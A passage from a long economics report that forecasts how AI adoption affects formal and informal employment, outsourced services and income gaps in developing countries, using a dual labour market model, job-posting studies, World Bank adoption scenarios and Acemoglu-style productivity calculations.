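| Total deviation over 20 quarters, in thousandths | Elasticity 1.5 | Elasticity 0.8 |
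|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Real wage | +4.5 | +16.6 to +16.7 |

At 1.5, formal employment falls and informal employment grows. The wage still rises because formal output and household incomes grow, and households spend some of the extra money on informal services such as haircuts and street food. That raises the price of those services and therefore the value of an hour of informal work.

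Displaced workers account for only about a fifth of the growth in informal work. The two sectors start at the same size, so a formal loss of 0.1 can't explain all of an informal gain of 0.5 or 0.6. The rest comes from people working more hours because the wage has gone up.

At 0.8, formal and informal employment both grow. Informal employment grows slightly faster, so its share of work rises a little even in this favourable case. Because the share rises in both cases, a forecaster who watched only that measure could not tell the two cases apart.

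All these effects are tiny, and the model is more useful for working out their direction than their size. If the results are read as proportions, the formal loss averages about five jobs per million in each quarter, partly because the simulated price cut is small and temporary. Half of the cut is gone in under two years, while actual AI prices have fallen much further and stayed down. Scaling the result up to a halving of the price gives about 350 formal jobs per million, but that figure isn't reliable either, because the model's equations are approximations for small changes. The model may also understate the loss. On the same scale, formal employment falls by 0.2 to 0.5 in the Latin American estimates that Montes-Rojas and colleagues use as a benchmark, though those estimates describe local labour markets and not whole economies.

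### Barbers and tailors

Informal owners in the model gain at both elasticities without using any AI. Informal wages always make up 65 percent of informal sales, so if the wage and the number of informal workers both rise, sales and profits must rise too. (A separate welfare breakdown in the paper shows informal labour income falling at 0.8. That is hard to square with rising wages and employment, and a forecaster should not use it.)

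This gain depends on informal firms selling things that formal firms don't. A barber benefits when factory workers have more to spend, but a tailor may lose customers if an automated clothing factory cuts its prices. The model allows for this difference with another elasticity, which measures how readily households switch between formal and informal goods.

In the main version, where households switch moderately, formal employment falls only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers is above about 1.35. If households switch easily, that threshold rises to about 1.88, because formal firms win more customers and need more staff to serve them. The informal sector then takes in fewer people. If households hardly switch, growth in formal output raises demand for informal services enough to push up wages, and formal employment can fall even at elasticities that would otherwise raise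 it. The textbook rule that jobs disappear once the elasticity passes 1 is therefore unreliable for a whole economy.

A forecaster can sort a real country's informal businesses by trade. Transport, repairs and prepared food depend mostly on local incomes, while clothing, furniture and packaged food compete with factories. If many informal workers are in trades that compete with factories, the forecaster should expect more closures than the main version of the model implies.

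### Testing the model's assumptions

The model's most important assumption for workers is that both sectors pay the same. Informal workers produce far less than formal ones, so moving from a formal job to an informal one usually means a large loss of income, which the model omits.

Suppose 100 formal workers earn 500 dollars a month and 100 informal workers earn 200. If ten people move from formal to informal work, total pay falls from 70,000 to 67,000 dollars. All wages would then have to rise by about 4.5 percent to restore the original average, and the ten who moved would still earn less than half of their old pay. The model's higher average wage is therefore not evidence that displaced workers are better off. Montes-Rojas and colleagues warn that their model has a single representative household, so it can't show which workers gain or lose.

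Free movement is also doubtful, because office workers displaced by AI may not want informal work or be able to find it quickly. In parts of the Middle East and North Africa, youth unemployment exceeds 25 to 30 percent and is concentrated among the educated, according to the World Bank's 2026 report. Some displaced clerks there would probably wait for another formal job, so unemployment could rise before informal work does.

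Some informal firms use AI, but assuming that none do may be accurate enough for now. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, measures how concentrated the value of AI use is within each country. Its index is near 1 in developing economies, where a small professional group gets most of the value, and averages 0.4 to 0.5 in high-income ones. Cost is part of the reason. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Labor Markets in Developing Countries* (Cruces, Amarante and Lotitto, 2024) cites prices of 20 to 30 dollars per user per month for basic workplace AI licences, about a fifth of the average profit in the Kenyan adviser trial. Free chatbots avoid that cost but can do less.

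If cheap tools did make informal firms more productive, formal employment could fall because workers would have a better alternative to a formal job. In the model, formal firms then have to pay more, and they hire slightly fewer people. Hourly earnings in informal work can help to distinguish this from displacement. If they fall while informal work grows, displaced workers are probably crowding in. If they rise, better tools or stronger local demand is the likelier cause.

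The elasticity is the least well-supported number in the model, because no one has estimated it for AI in Latin America. Montes-Rojas and colleagues chose 1.5 and 0.8 from a range based on indirect evidence about occupations. Estimates from American manufacturing data are 0.5 to 0.7 for ordinary machinery, which would make machinery a complement to labour, but AI that answers letters may replace people more easily than machinery does.

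The elasticity may not have a single national value. A study by the ILO and the World Bank found that AI could affect 26 to 38 percent of Latin American jobs, but that only 2 to 5 percent face a serious risk of automation, while 8 to 14 percent could become more productive. Running the model with a high elasticity for call-centre and clerical work and a low one for teaching and medicine would be more realistic than using one figure for all jobs.

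### When customers abroad automate

The Philippines has about 1.3 million workers in outsourced business services. If an American bank replaces its call centre in Manila with an AI voice agent, the jobs there disappear even if no Philippine firm adopts AI. Cruces and colleagues list this reorganisation of production between countries among the main ways generative AI differs from earlier computing, and argue that a debate centred on skilled workers in rich countries has neglected it.

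Exported work has its own adoption threshold because the foreign customer decides whether to automate. In the fragmented economy from the threshold calculation, a local firm that pays its clerks 3,000 dollars a year needs 100 workers before AI pays for itself. Suppose a foreign bank buys similar work there for 10,000 dollars per worker, a price that includes the supplier's offices, managers and profit. With the same technology, the bank saves 900 dollars per worker after running costs, so its threshold is about 22 workers. If it buys the work of 500 people, it will automate long before the local firm does.

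Low wages and small firms slow automation at home, but they protect people who work for customers abroad much less. A forecaster should calculate a separate threshold for each large export service, using the customer's size and the price it pays.

AI that helps customer-support agents can also reduce their number. If every agent in a country became 15 percent more productive, as in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' customer-support study, the same volume of calls would need 13 percent fewer agents. Call volume would have to rise 15 percent to keep them all employed. Cheaper service might bring in that much new business, particularly if translation tools let agents serve customers in more languages, but this is not guaranteed.

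A supplier that doesn't adopt the assistant is worse off than this average suggests. If its competitors pass on their savings, it has to either cut prices without having cut costs or lose the contract. Jobs could then move from one outsourcing firm to another, or from Manila to Bangalore, even if total employment in outsourcing held steady.

According to the World Bank's 2026 report, some studies of AI's effect on trade in services find that it increases outsourcing to developing countries, others find no measurable effect, and others find losses on online freelancing platforms. These findings may be compatible, because the studies cover different kinds of work and, in some cases, AI from before ChatGPT. For example, a client can drop a freelancer who sells one translation at a time more easily than a supplier with a three-year contract and access to its customer records.

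Countries are too broad a unit for this part of a forecast. The World Bank's report names Egypt among the regional service exporters where AI could cause substantial job losses. It also names Egypt among the countries where AI is more likely to raise export-linked employment, because AI can assist with many of those jobs but not replace them. Both could be true of different occupations, so a forecaster should list a country's exports before deciding whether AI threatens its jobs.

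The same can happen with goods when robots make production at home cheaper than imports. In *Robots and Reshoring* (2020), Marius Faber compared local labour markets in Mexico and found that robots in the United States reduced employment in the places whose exports were most exposed to them. Comparisons between places don't give a national total, since some people who lose work in one town find it in another. Still, the result shows that a factory town can lose jobs because of robots used in another country. Banga and te Velde describe the same risk in their forecast for Kenyan furniture.

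In Montes-Rojas and colleagues' model, incomes rise because domestic firms get cheaper AI and produce more. This wage result does not apply to losses from trade, because when a foreign customer automates, the savings stay abroad and export income at home falls. Barbers and food sellers then lose customers just as displaced workers start competing with them.

### What job postings show

The broadest evidence on job losses comes from online job advertisements. *Who Takes the Hit?* (2026), by Jingyun Huang, Yan Liu, He Wang and Shu Yu, is a background paper for the World Bank's 2026 report. It covers postings in 84 economies, half of them high-income, from 2021 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, postings for jobs that AI can easily replace fell markedly in high-income countries. The fall in other countries was much smaller and not statistically significant.

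Liu, Wang and Yu, three of the four authors, made such a comparison in an earlier study of 285 million American job postings. They compared occupations that AI can easily replace with others that are equally exposed but harder to replace, before and after ChatGPT's release. If postings fell by 30 percent in the first group and 10 percent in the second, they would attribute the 20-point difference to AI. That estimate would be wrong if something else hit the easily replaced jobs at the same time. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, for example, and technology companies cut back on hiring programmers.

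The 84-economy result seems to support the idea that slow adoption shelters a country, but an average for all poorer countries gives little information about the few that sell office services abroad. The World Bank also warns that the data don't fully represent low- and middle-income countries.

| South Asian result | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 1.6% fewer postings | High and low exposure to AI (the upper and lower quartiles), across 196,202 firms |
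| About 20% fewer monthly listings | The most exposed white-collar jobs that AI can readily replace |
| 24% fewer postings for call-centre agents | Call-centre agents and machine operators |
| 41% growth against 96% | The most exposed jobs that AI does not complement, and the least exposed jobs |

The World Bank's 2026 report describes the 1.6 percent as a decline in job postings after ChatGPT's release, but according to the note to its chart, the figure corresponds to a rise in exposure from the lower quartile to the upper. It therefore measures how much worse hiring went where exposure was high than where it was low, and total hiring could have risen or fallen.

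Listings for the most exposed jobs grew by 41 percent on average, while those for the least exposed jobs grew by 96 percent, according to the World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* (2025). If both groups started with 100 listings, they would end with 141 and 196, so the most exposed group would have 28 percent fewer listings than the other even though its listings had grown. The 24 percent fall for call-centre agents is also relative, so forecasters should not subtract any of these percentages from current employment.

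The decline in postings was larger among firms with international connections, meaning the South Asian affiliates of multinational companies and suppliers with foreign customers, than among local firms. This could be because customers abroad were automating or taking work back, but multinationals may also have used AI inside their South Asian offices sooner than local firms did. Postings would fall in either case, so they can't show which explanation is right. Contract data would help, because a supplier loses the order when a customer takes the work back but keeps it when the supplier itself automates.

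### Why small losses can matter

Few South Asian jobs are at high risk from AI. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* classes about 22 percent of jobs as exposed to AI. This includes around 15 percent of all jobs that are likely to benefit because people remain essential to them, and only 7 percent that lack that protection.

Even a large drop in hiring for that 7 percent would barely change total employment at first. Suppose new hires normally fill a tenth of these jobs each year. If hiring falls by 20 percent and departures stay the same, employment in these jobs is 2 percent lower after a year than it would have been, and total employment is 0.14 percent lower.

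Output and growth could suffer much more than employment, since a small sector can contribute a large share of growth. In Kenya, finance, information technology and professional services accounted for 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank's 2026 report. If an economy grows by 5 percent a year and these services contribute 19 percent of that, halving their contribution lowers growth to about 4.5 percent. After ten years, output would be around 4 percent smaller than otherwise, and a forecast that counted only jobs would miss most of this loss.

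These sectors also employ many of the people who buy from informal businesses. In South Asia, exposed jobs account for 42 percent of wage earnings, almost twice their share of employment. A call-centre salary may support a driver, a cook and several market traders, whose own jobs would not look exposed to AI. They would sell less if that salary were lost.

Young people could feel the effects first. When firms stop hiring, they seldom announce it, and their current staff may notice nothing, but new graduates find fewer openings. In South Asia, workers aged 21 to 25 have the highest exposure to AI after the World Bank adjusts for how well AI complements each job. A study of Chinese job postings also found that entry-level jobs were hit disproportionately.

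Forecasts differ on how soon the gains will make up for such losses. In its report, the World Bank expects AI to complement workers in developing countries in the near term, because most of them do manual work. The ILO, describing a study of 135 countries conducted jointly with the World Bank, warns that disruption in developing economies may arrive before the productivity gains. Both could be right, since most workers may face little risk for now while those in exposed jobs lose work before others learn to use the tools. According to figures cited by Montes-Rojas and colleagues, people without adequate digital access hold about 17 million Latin American jobs that AI could make more productive. Poor access does not protect outsourced clerks from losing work, because they already work online.

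### What job postings cannot show

Job postings show firms' demand for new workers, but they don't show who leaves, what happens to them or how much they earn afterwards. A single posting may also be for one vacancy or for fifty. South Asian postings come disproportionately from high-wage, urban, white-collar employers, and they miss informal hiring, such as when a street seller takes on a cousin as a helper.

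This leaves out most of the people whom AI could affect. In South Asia, 17 percent of informal workers are exposed to AI, compared with 60 percent of formal workers, but 90 percent of workers are informal. Out of every 100 workers, about 15 are therefore informal and exposed, and 6 are formal and exposed. Informal workers make up about seven in ten of all exposed workers.

Job postings also can't test the main prediction of the dual labour market model, that people who lose formal jobs move into informal work. Testing it requires interviewing the same people several times and asking about unregistered work. Researchers could compare cities that depend heavily on outsourcing with similar cities that don't, and check whether former call-centre and office workers end up in informal jobs, in other formal jobs or unemployed. They should also record the hourly earnings of people who were informal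 all along. If those earnings fall mainly in the outsourcing cities after foreign contracts end, automation abroad is probably lowering the pay of workers who have never used AI or had a foreign customer.

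## Putting the forecast together and testing it

The World Bank's 2026 report contains scenarios for the share of people who will use AI in high-income countries and in all others. In the baseline, which the Bank considers most likely, AI use follows an S-curve like the internet's, growing slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. The gap between the two groups of countries widens from 24 percentage points in 2025 to 46 in 2035. By 2055, 95 percent of people in high-income countries and 75 percent elsewhere use AI.

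In a second scenario, use grows in a straight line and reaches 95 percent everywhere by 2055, which would cut the gap to about 16 points by 2035. The Bank thinks this is unlikely because use in poorer countries would have to grow much faster than in rich ones.

Whether the baseline gap widens depends on the date and on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. According to the Bank, the straight-line scenario takes use in poorer countries to nearly 20 times today's level by 2035. That implies that only about 1.7 percent of people there used ChatGPT in 2025, against about 26 percent in high-income countries. In the baseline, use in poorer countries rises more than tenfold by 2035, to at least 17 percent, while use in rich countries rises to about two and a half times its 2025 level. People in rich countries are then less than 4 times as likely to use AI as people in poorer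 countries, down from 15 times in 2025, but the gap in percentage points nearly doubles. By 2055 that gap falls to 20 points, slightly less than in 2025.

### What the exposure scenarios count

The Bank also projects exposure to AI. In its moderate scenario, 2.5 percent of the occupations not yet exposed become exposed each year, and exposure in low- and middle-income countries reaches 25 percent of employment in 2035. If those countries also move towards the rich countries' mix of occupations, fast enough to match it within 40 years, exposure reaches just above 30 percent. In the advanced scenario, AI spreads to routine manual work, 10 percent of the occupations still unexposed become exposed each year, and exposure passes 50 percent of employment.

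The starting level is harder to determine. The Bank writes that exposure in poorer countries is about half that in rich ones, but it doesn't make clear which group it means by "about one-third of employment". It must mean rich countries, which puts poorer ones at around 17 percent. Poorer countries can't start at a third, because the moderate scenario puts them at 25 percent and only adds exposed occupations. But the Bank also says that rapid technical progress would raise exposure fourfold. Starting from around 17 percent, that would give about 67 percent, while a result just over 50 percent would imply a starting level of about 13 percent.

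The advanced scenario also has 75 percent of *occupations* exposed by 2035. The share of workers exposed is lower in poor countries, because a few occupations with little exposure, such as farm labour, employ a large share of people there.

Other published figures measure different things. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation by generative AI, against 14.2 percent in high-income countries. This excludes jobs that AI would mainly assist. Treating 4.5 percent as today's level and 25 percent as the level in 2035 would therefore show a fivefold rise, most of it caused by the change of measure.

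The Bank concludes from these scenarios that adoption will matter more than technical progress, because the rapid scenarios multiply adoption by 20 and exposure by only 4. Much of this contrast comes from the starting levels. Exposure starts at 17 percent, so it can't grow more than sixfold, while adoption starts at 1.7 percent and has room to grow nearly sixtyfold. When the scenarios are compared with each other in 2035, adoption and technical progress matter about equally. Moving from the baseline to the straight line roughly doubles adoption, from 17 to 33 percent, and moving from moderate to advanced AI roughly doubles exposure, from 25 to over 50 percent.

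### Weaknesses of the adoption scenarios

Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026*, list the data behind the adoption scenarios. The traffic figures cover only ChatGPT and run from November 2022 to May 2025, so the "2025" starting point rests on five months of data and includes nothing from the past year and a half. The starting level for poorer countries also looks low compared with the Bank's other estimates of around 5 percent of internet users in middle-income countries, perhaps because the starting level counts only visits from phones.

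It is hard to tell from two and a half years of data where an S-curve will level off. The World Bank assumed the ceilings of 95 and 75 percent, and they determine much of the path leading up to them. The internet is also an awkward model for the baseline, because the Bank says in the same report that AI is spreading faster than the internet did.

The bigger problem for forecasting automation is that the adoption scenarios count people who use AI, not the amount of work automated. The other data that Nayyar and colleagues list for the scenarios are population, working-age population and the employment rate. The scenarios don't account for firm size, informality or depth of use, so use could reach 75 percent of people with very little work automated. They are a reasonable guide to who will have access to AI, including informal workers, but a poor guide to how much work it will do.

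### A forecast by segment

A forecast for firms can start from what each kind of firm uses now and let use grow at a slow or a fast pace. The simplest S-curve multiplies the *odds*, meaning the number of users for each non-user, by the same amount every year:

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,m^t$$

Here $p_0$ is the share of firms using the technology now, $p_t$ is the share after $t$ years and $m$ is the yearly multiplier. If 20 percent of firms use a tool, there is one user for every four non-users. If $m$ is 2, a year later there would be two users for every four non-users, so 33 percent of firms would use it.

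The World Bank's baseline implies an $m$ of about 1.3 for people in poorer countries. The fast case uses the European Union, where the share of firms using AI rose from 8 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in early 2025, which gives an $m$ of about 1.7. The table applies both values to a fragmented economy where 20 percent of workers are in formal firms with 20 or more people, 10 percent are in formal firms with 5 to 19, and 70 percent work informally or in tiny businesses.

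| Share of firms using | Larger formal | Small formal | Informal and tiny | All, weighted by workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, 2026 | 27% | 17% | 5% | 11% |
| Chatbots, 2031 | 58–84% | 43–74% | 16–43% | 27–54% |
| Agents or automation, 2026 | 14% | 8% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Agents or automation, 2031 | 38–70% | 24–55% | 2–7% | 11–24% |
| Robots, 2026 | 3.5% | 1% | near 0 | under 1% |
| Robots, 2031 | 5% | 1% | near 0 | about 1% |

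The 2026 figures for formal firms' use of chatbots and agents are the World Bank's six-country averages, and those for informal businesses are guesses. The robot figures, included mainly to show the scale, are adapted from Nguyen's counts of firms that described automating recently. Those counts also include other machines. The robot figures grow at 7 to 9 percent a year, in line with robot installations and the number of robots in use.

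A forecaster with data for one country should use them instead of the averages, because a poor country doesn't always start from a low level of AI use. Firms in Kenya and Nigeria report using AI about as often as American firms do, while those in India, Jordan, Mexico and Thailand report using it less.

With its starting level fixed at 5 percent, the informal segment accounts for about 70 percent of the range for chatbots in the last column. If the true starting level could be anywhere from 2 to 15 percent, the range for the whole economy in 2031 is 21 to 74 percent instead of 27 to 54.

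The gap with a concentrated economy is even less certain. In the one from the earlier comparison of chatbot use, 46 percent of workers are in firms with a chatbot, and the gap today is 35 points. After five years it is 47 points if both economies follow the slow path and 37 if both follow the fast one. But it shrinks to 20 points if only the fragmented economy takes the fast path and grows to 64 if only the concentrated one does, so a single curve for the whole world can't settle whether the gap will widen or narrow.

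The agent rows are the ones to use in a forecast of jobs or output. They are also less reliable, because they are based on the assumption that small firms adopt agents as quickly as chatbots, which require less reorganisation. The lower ends of those ranges are safer estimates unless the setup cost falls.

### Five years in two economies

The threshold calculation shows how much the setup cost matters. In the two made-up economies, firms employing 91 percent of workers in the concentrated economy and 6 percent in the fragmented one find the technology worthwhile at a fixed cost of 20,000 dollars a year. Suppose first that the whole fixed cost halves every year. Then suppose that half of it is learning and reorganisation, which never gets cheaper, and only the other half falls. (The gaps come from unrounded shares.)

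| Year | Fixed cost, all of it halving | Concentrated | Fragmented | Gap in points | Fixed cost, only half of it halving | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | 91% | 6% | 84 | $20,000 | 84 |
| 1 | $10,000 | 95% | 10% | 85 | $15,000 | 85 |
| 2 | $5,000 | 99% | 14% | 84 | $12,500 | 85 |
| 3 | $2,500 | 100% | 22% | 78 | $11,250 | 85 |
| 4 | $1,250 | 100% | 33% | 67 | $10,625 | 85 |
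| 5 | $625 | 100% | 50% | 50 | $10,313 | 85 |

In the first case the gap falls to 50 points and would close in year seven. In the second it hardly changes, because the fixed cost cannot drop below 10,000 dollars and the fragmented economy's threshold stays above 50 workers.

For the first two years, the two cases look almost the same. In the concentrated economy, the last firms are still adopting AI, while in the fragmented one, the firm-size threshold is falling through sizes that account for few workers. Even if the economies have not begun to converge by 2028, they could still converge substantially later.

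The size of these gaps depends on how rare large firms are in the fragmented economy, which we represented with an exponent of 1.6. That value was a guess. In the first case, the gap falls from 90 to 68 points with an exponent of 2, and from 51 to 20 points with an exponent of 1.2. With either exponent, the gap barely changes if half the cost stays the same.

The example also assumes that learning and reorganisation cost 10,000 dollars in both economies. If they consist of staff time at local wages, they cost only 750 dollars in the fragmented economy. Coverage there then reaches 37 percent after five years, and the gap narrows to 58 percentage points, even though this part of the cost does not fall over time.

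Surveys that only count users can't tell these cases apart. They would also need to record the hours a small firm spends on a tool before it starts to benefit from it, who worked those hours and at what wage, and any fees paid to outsiders. Interviewers would have to ask similar firms the same questions each year and include owners who gave up, since those who succeeded probably had the lowest costs.

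### The dispute over pace

Prices for AI models are falling much faster than the fixed cost in the example. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall a year, and cites work that found declines of about 3-fold and 24-fold on two mathematics tests. Small firms may not have to wait for a supplier to pass on the savings, because the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

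Model prices mostly affect the running cost. Cutting the 100-dollar subscription to nothing, with the fixed cost unchanged, raises coverage in the fragmented economy only from 6 to 8 percent. If the whole fixed cost fell 13-fold a year, however, the technology would pay for itself at every firm in that economy by the second year. If it fell 5-fold a year, this would take three years.

The case for expecting faster change is that past forecasts of AI progress were mostly too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. Todd was more bullish than most, but he expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end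 of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September.

Other scorecards are more mixed. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent, but forecasters were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the pace in their own scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent.

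On the other side, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society but argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace more than the technology will. Two of them made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

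Todd's own results give this second view some support. Forecasters were furthest off about what models can do and closer about how much people use them. Most expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent. Most also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and were right. Revenue is the main exception. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to earn 90 billion dollars a year by the end of 2026, but by July they were already earning at a rate of 100 billion. Revenue doesn't measure how deeply customers used AI, however.

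For small firms in poor countries, the evidence so far favours Kapoor and colleagues. Model prices have been falling steeply, yet only 8 percent of small formal firms in the World Bank's six countries use agents or automate processes with AI. Either a large part of their cost has not fallen with model prices, or something other than cost is stopping them. This could change quickly, so a forecast should include both the stuck-cost path and the halving path. Probabilities of 60 percent for the first and 40 percent for the second would be defensible, though they are only a judgement. The expected gap after five years would then be about 71 points, but neither path produces that gap, so it is better to publish both results with their probabilities.

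Better models could also widen the gap in automation without changing adoption much. If the technology saved 30 percent of the wage bill instead of 10, with the original fixed cost, it would replace 29 percent of paid work in the concentrated economy, up from 9. In the poorer, fragmented economy, the share would rise from 0.6 to about 4 percent. That is a larger proportional increase, but the gap would still grow from 8 percentage points to 25.

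### Could AI agents do the reorganising?

A strong reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that learning and reorganisation are also tasks, and AI may come to do them. An agent could match the stock list to suppliers' invoices and ask the owner a few questions about how she gives credit. The subscription would then cover much of what a consultant charges for.

Agents would have to cut this part of the cost quickly to make much difference within five years. If it fell by 20 percent a year while the rest halved, the fragmented economy's threshold would be about 18 workers after five years and the gap would still be 82 points.

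They would also have to work without much checking. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 report in which six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were tested on the group's own work tasks. None met its standard for an employee. Those tasks are probably harder than setting up a shop's accounts, but a research group has experts who notice a bad result, while a shopkeeper may find out only when a supplier complains. A firm that sells the same setup to a thousand grocers could do that checking once for each kind of problem, so trades with many similar businesses are the first places to look for a change.

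Some of the difficulty of adoption would remain even with a perfect agent. The owner still has to decide whether the agent may spend money, persuade a nephew who has always kept the books, and accept that sales are now recorded where a tax inspector might see them.

The World Bank points out that businesses built around AI from the start have no old routines to change, so adoption could rise even if existing firms don't change.

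### If larger firms displace smaller ones

Adoption can also spread because the firms that have AI grow. In the fragmented economy, adopters begin with 6 percent of workers. If their workforce grew 10 percent a year while the total number of workers stayed constant, they would have 10 percent after five years. Halving the fixed cost every year would raise the share to 50 percent in that time, and adopters would have to grow by more than 50 percent a year to match it. Falling costs could therefore spread AI far more than the growth of existing adopters over five years, but growth could contribute more over twenty.

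Counting workers may miss the change altogether, because a firm that automates can take its rivals' customers without hiring their staff. For example, a delivery company that uses AI to plan stock and routes might win a fifth of a city's grocery sales with a few hundred employees. Shopkeepers who lose sales may keep their shops open and earn less. The share of workers in adopting firms would then barely change, despite the large shift in sales.

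A forecaster can split any rise in adoption into the part that comes from more adoption among firms of the same size and the part that comes from workers or sales moving between firms of different sizes. If the rise comes from the first part, small firms are catching up. If nearly all of it comes from the second, the national figure rises just as much, but many small owners are worse off.

### Dates and results that would show an error

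The ranges in the table below come from the segment forecast and the five-year example, unless marked otherwise. All are for fragmented economies except the one for robot installations, which is global.

| What to check | When | Forecast too slow if | Forecast too fast if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use for work in informal firms, in a first proper survey | End of 2027 | above 15% | below 2% |
| Chatbots in small formal firms, same six countries and questions | Spring 2028 | above 37% | below 26% |
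| Agents or automation in the same small firms | Spring 2028 | above 20% | below 13% |
| Full setup cost for a ten-worker firm, including staff time | End of 2028 | under 25% of the 2026 level | over 60% of it |
| Extra output from AI with the same workforce, as reported by firms | Spring 2029 | above 21% | below 2% |
| Robots | End of 2029 | arm and fitting sell for under $15,000 | installations fall well short of 806,000 a year |
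| Share of people using any AI chatbot, low- and middle-income countries | 2030 | above 17% | below 5% |

The output row uses firms' own expectations. In the World Bank's survey, firms in the six developing countries thought AI would most likely raise their output by 11 percent in three years if they kept the same number of workers. They expected 2 percent in a slower scenario and 21 percent in a faster one. American firms expected 7 percent, with a much narrower range of 3 to 8 percent. The firms in developing countries may be more optimistic because they have less experience with AI, and surveying the same firms again in 2029 would test this.

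The last row tests the Bank's baseline. In the straight-line scenario, use in poorer countries reaches about 17 percent in 2030, roughly the level the baseline reaches in 2035. The test should count use of all chatbots, because ChatGPT's traffic could fall if people switched to its rivals.

A survey result that differs only slightly from the forecast is weak evidence against it. A survey of 360 firms, the size of the Kenyan and Thai samples, has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points around a figure of 30 percent, and a larger one for small firms alone. A difference is stronger evidence if it exceeds that margin and appears in several countries.

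The forecast's misses can help settle the dispute over pace. If small firms' use of chatbots grows faster than forecast, while their use of agents grows more slowly and setup costs fall more slowly, cheap models are reaching firms that still can't reorganise around them, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect. If setup costs fall by three-quarters by the end of 2028, the halving path is the better guide, even if adoption has hardly changed by then, because most of the catching up in the example comes after the second year. If the first survey of informal firms finds that 15 percent use AI, where the forecast assumed 5, the forecaster should raise the starting level but leave the growth rate alone until a second survey shows how fast use is rising.

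## Turning adoption into income gaps between and within countries

To turn a forecast of AI adoption into one of incomes, economists multiply the share of the economy where AI cuts costs by the size of the cut. If bookkeeping makes up 5 percent of a country's costs and AI makes it 20 percent cheaper, the country frees 1 percent of its labour and equipment for other uses, and output can rise by about 1 percent.

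This shortcut is a version of Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. It gives the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. The theorem holds for small changes in an economy that already uses its resources well. It also assumes that the freed workers find equally productive work, an assumption that matters a great deal in poor countries.

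### An early estimate for the United States

The best-known use of the theorem is by the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024. *AI Economics* (2026) sets out the full formula:

$$\text{TFP gain} \approx \text{tasks exposed} \times \text{share worth automating} \times \text{labour saving} \times \text{labour share}$$

The labour share is there because AI saves wages, and wages are only part of what a task costs.

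Acemoglu treated 20 percent of American tasks, weighted by pay, as exposed to AI. He assumed that using AI would be profitable for 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks, and that it would cut their labour cost by 27 percent. The resulting productivity gain is usually given as 0.66 percent, which implies a labour share of about 53 percent. His April 2024 draft gave 0.71 percent, as Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) reported, and people still quote both figures. The 0.66 percent is the gain over the whole decade, whereas an estimate of "1 percentage point a year" amounts to about 10 percent over the same period.

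Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method in 2024 and forecast 6.8 percent over ten years. The two forecasts differ only in their inputs, which Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) list in *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study. Aghion and Bunel assumed that 60 percent of tasks were exposed to AI, that using AI would be cost-effective for half of these, and that it would save 40 percent of the labour cost.

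Acemoglu's inputs are outdated. He took his estimate that 23 percent of exposed tasks could be profitably automated within a decade from a study of computer vision, and AI prices have fallen steeply since. American workers already spend about 5 percent of their hours using generative AI, which is roughly the share of all tasks he expected AI to affect after a decade, although using it for an hour does not necessarily produce the 27 percent labor cost saving he assumed.

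Productivity measurements also suggest larger gains than Acemoglu's estimate, but all of them are imperfect. The World Bank's 2026 report cites a survey of 750 American finance chiefs, whose answers implied that AI raised labour productivity in finance and high-skill services by 0.8 percentage points in 2025. If those industries were a fifth of the economy and AI had no effect elsewhere, the national gain would be 0.16 points in one year, about twice Acemoglu's annual rate. Among 12,000 European firms, adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent on average between 2019 and 2024. American labour productivity in 2026 is also 2.2 percent above a January 2020 forecast, which the report attributes to AI. This is the weakest evidence of the three, because a pandemic and a burst of investment also came after the forecast. Labour productivity can also rise just because firms buy more equipment,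 so these figures aren't directly comparable with TFP.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects instead that the calculation leaves out faster research, which alone could double productivity growth. Hulten's theorem doesn't account for products that don't exist yet. For the United States, 0.66 percent now looks too low, and Cerutti and colleagues' low and high cases of 1.5 and 4.3 percent are a more sensible range.

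### The same calculation for a fragmented economy

The last column of the table below adapts Acemoglu's inputs to the made-up fragmented economy.

| Input | Acemoglu, United States | Aghion and Bunel | Fragmented economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 18% |
| Labour share | 53% | 57% | 53% |
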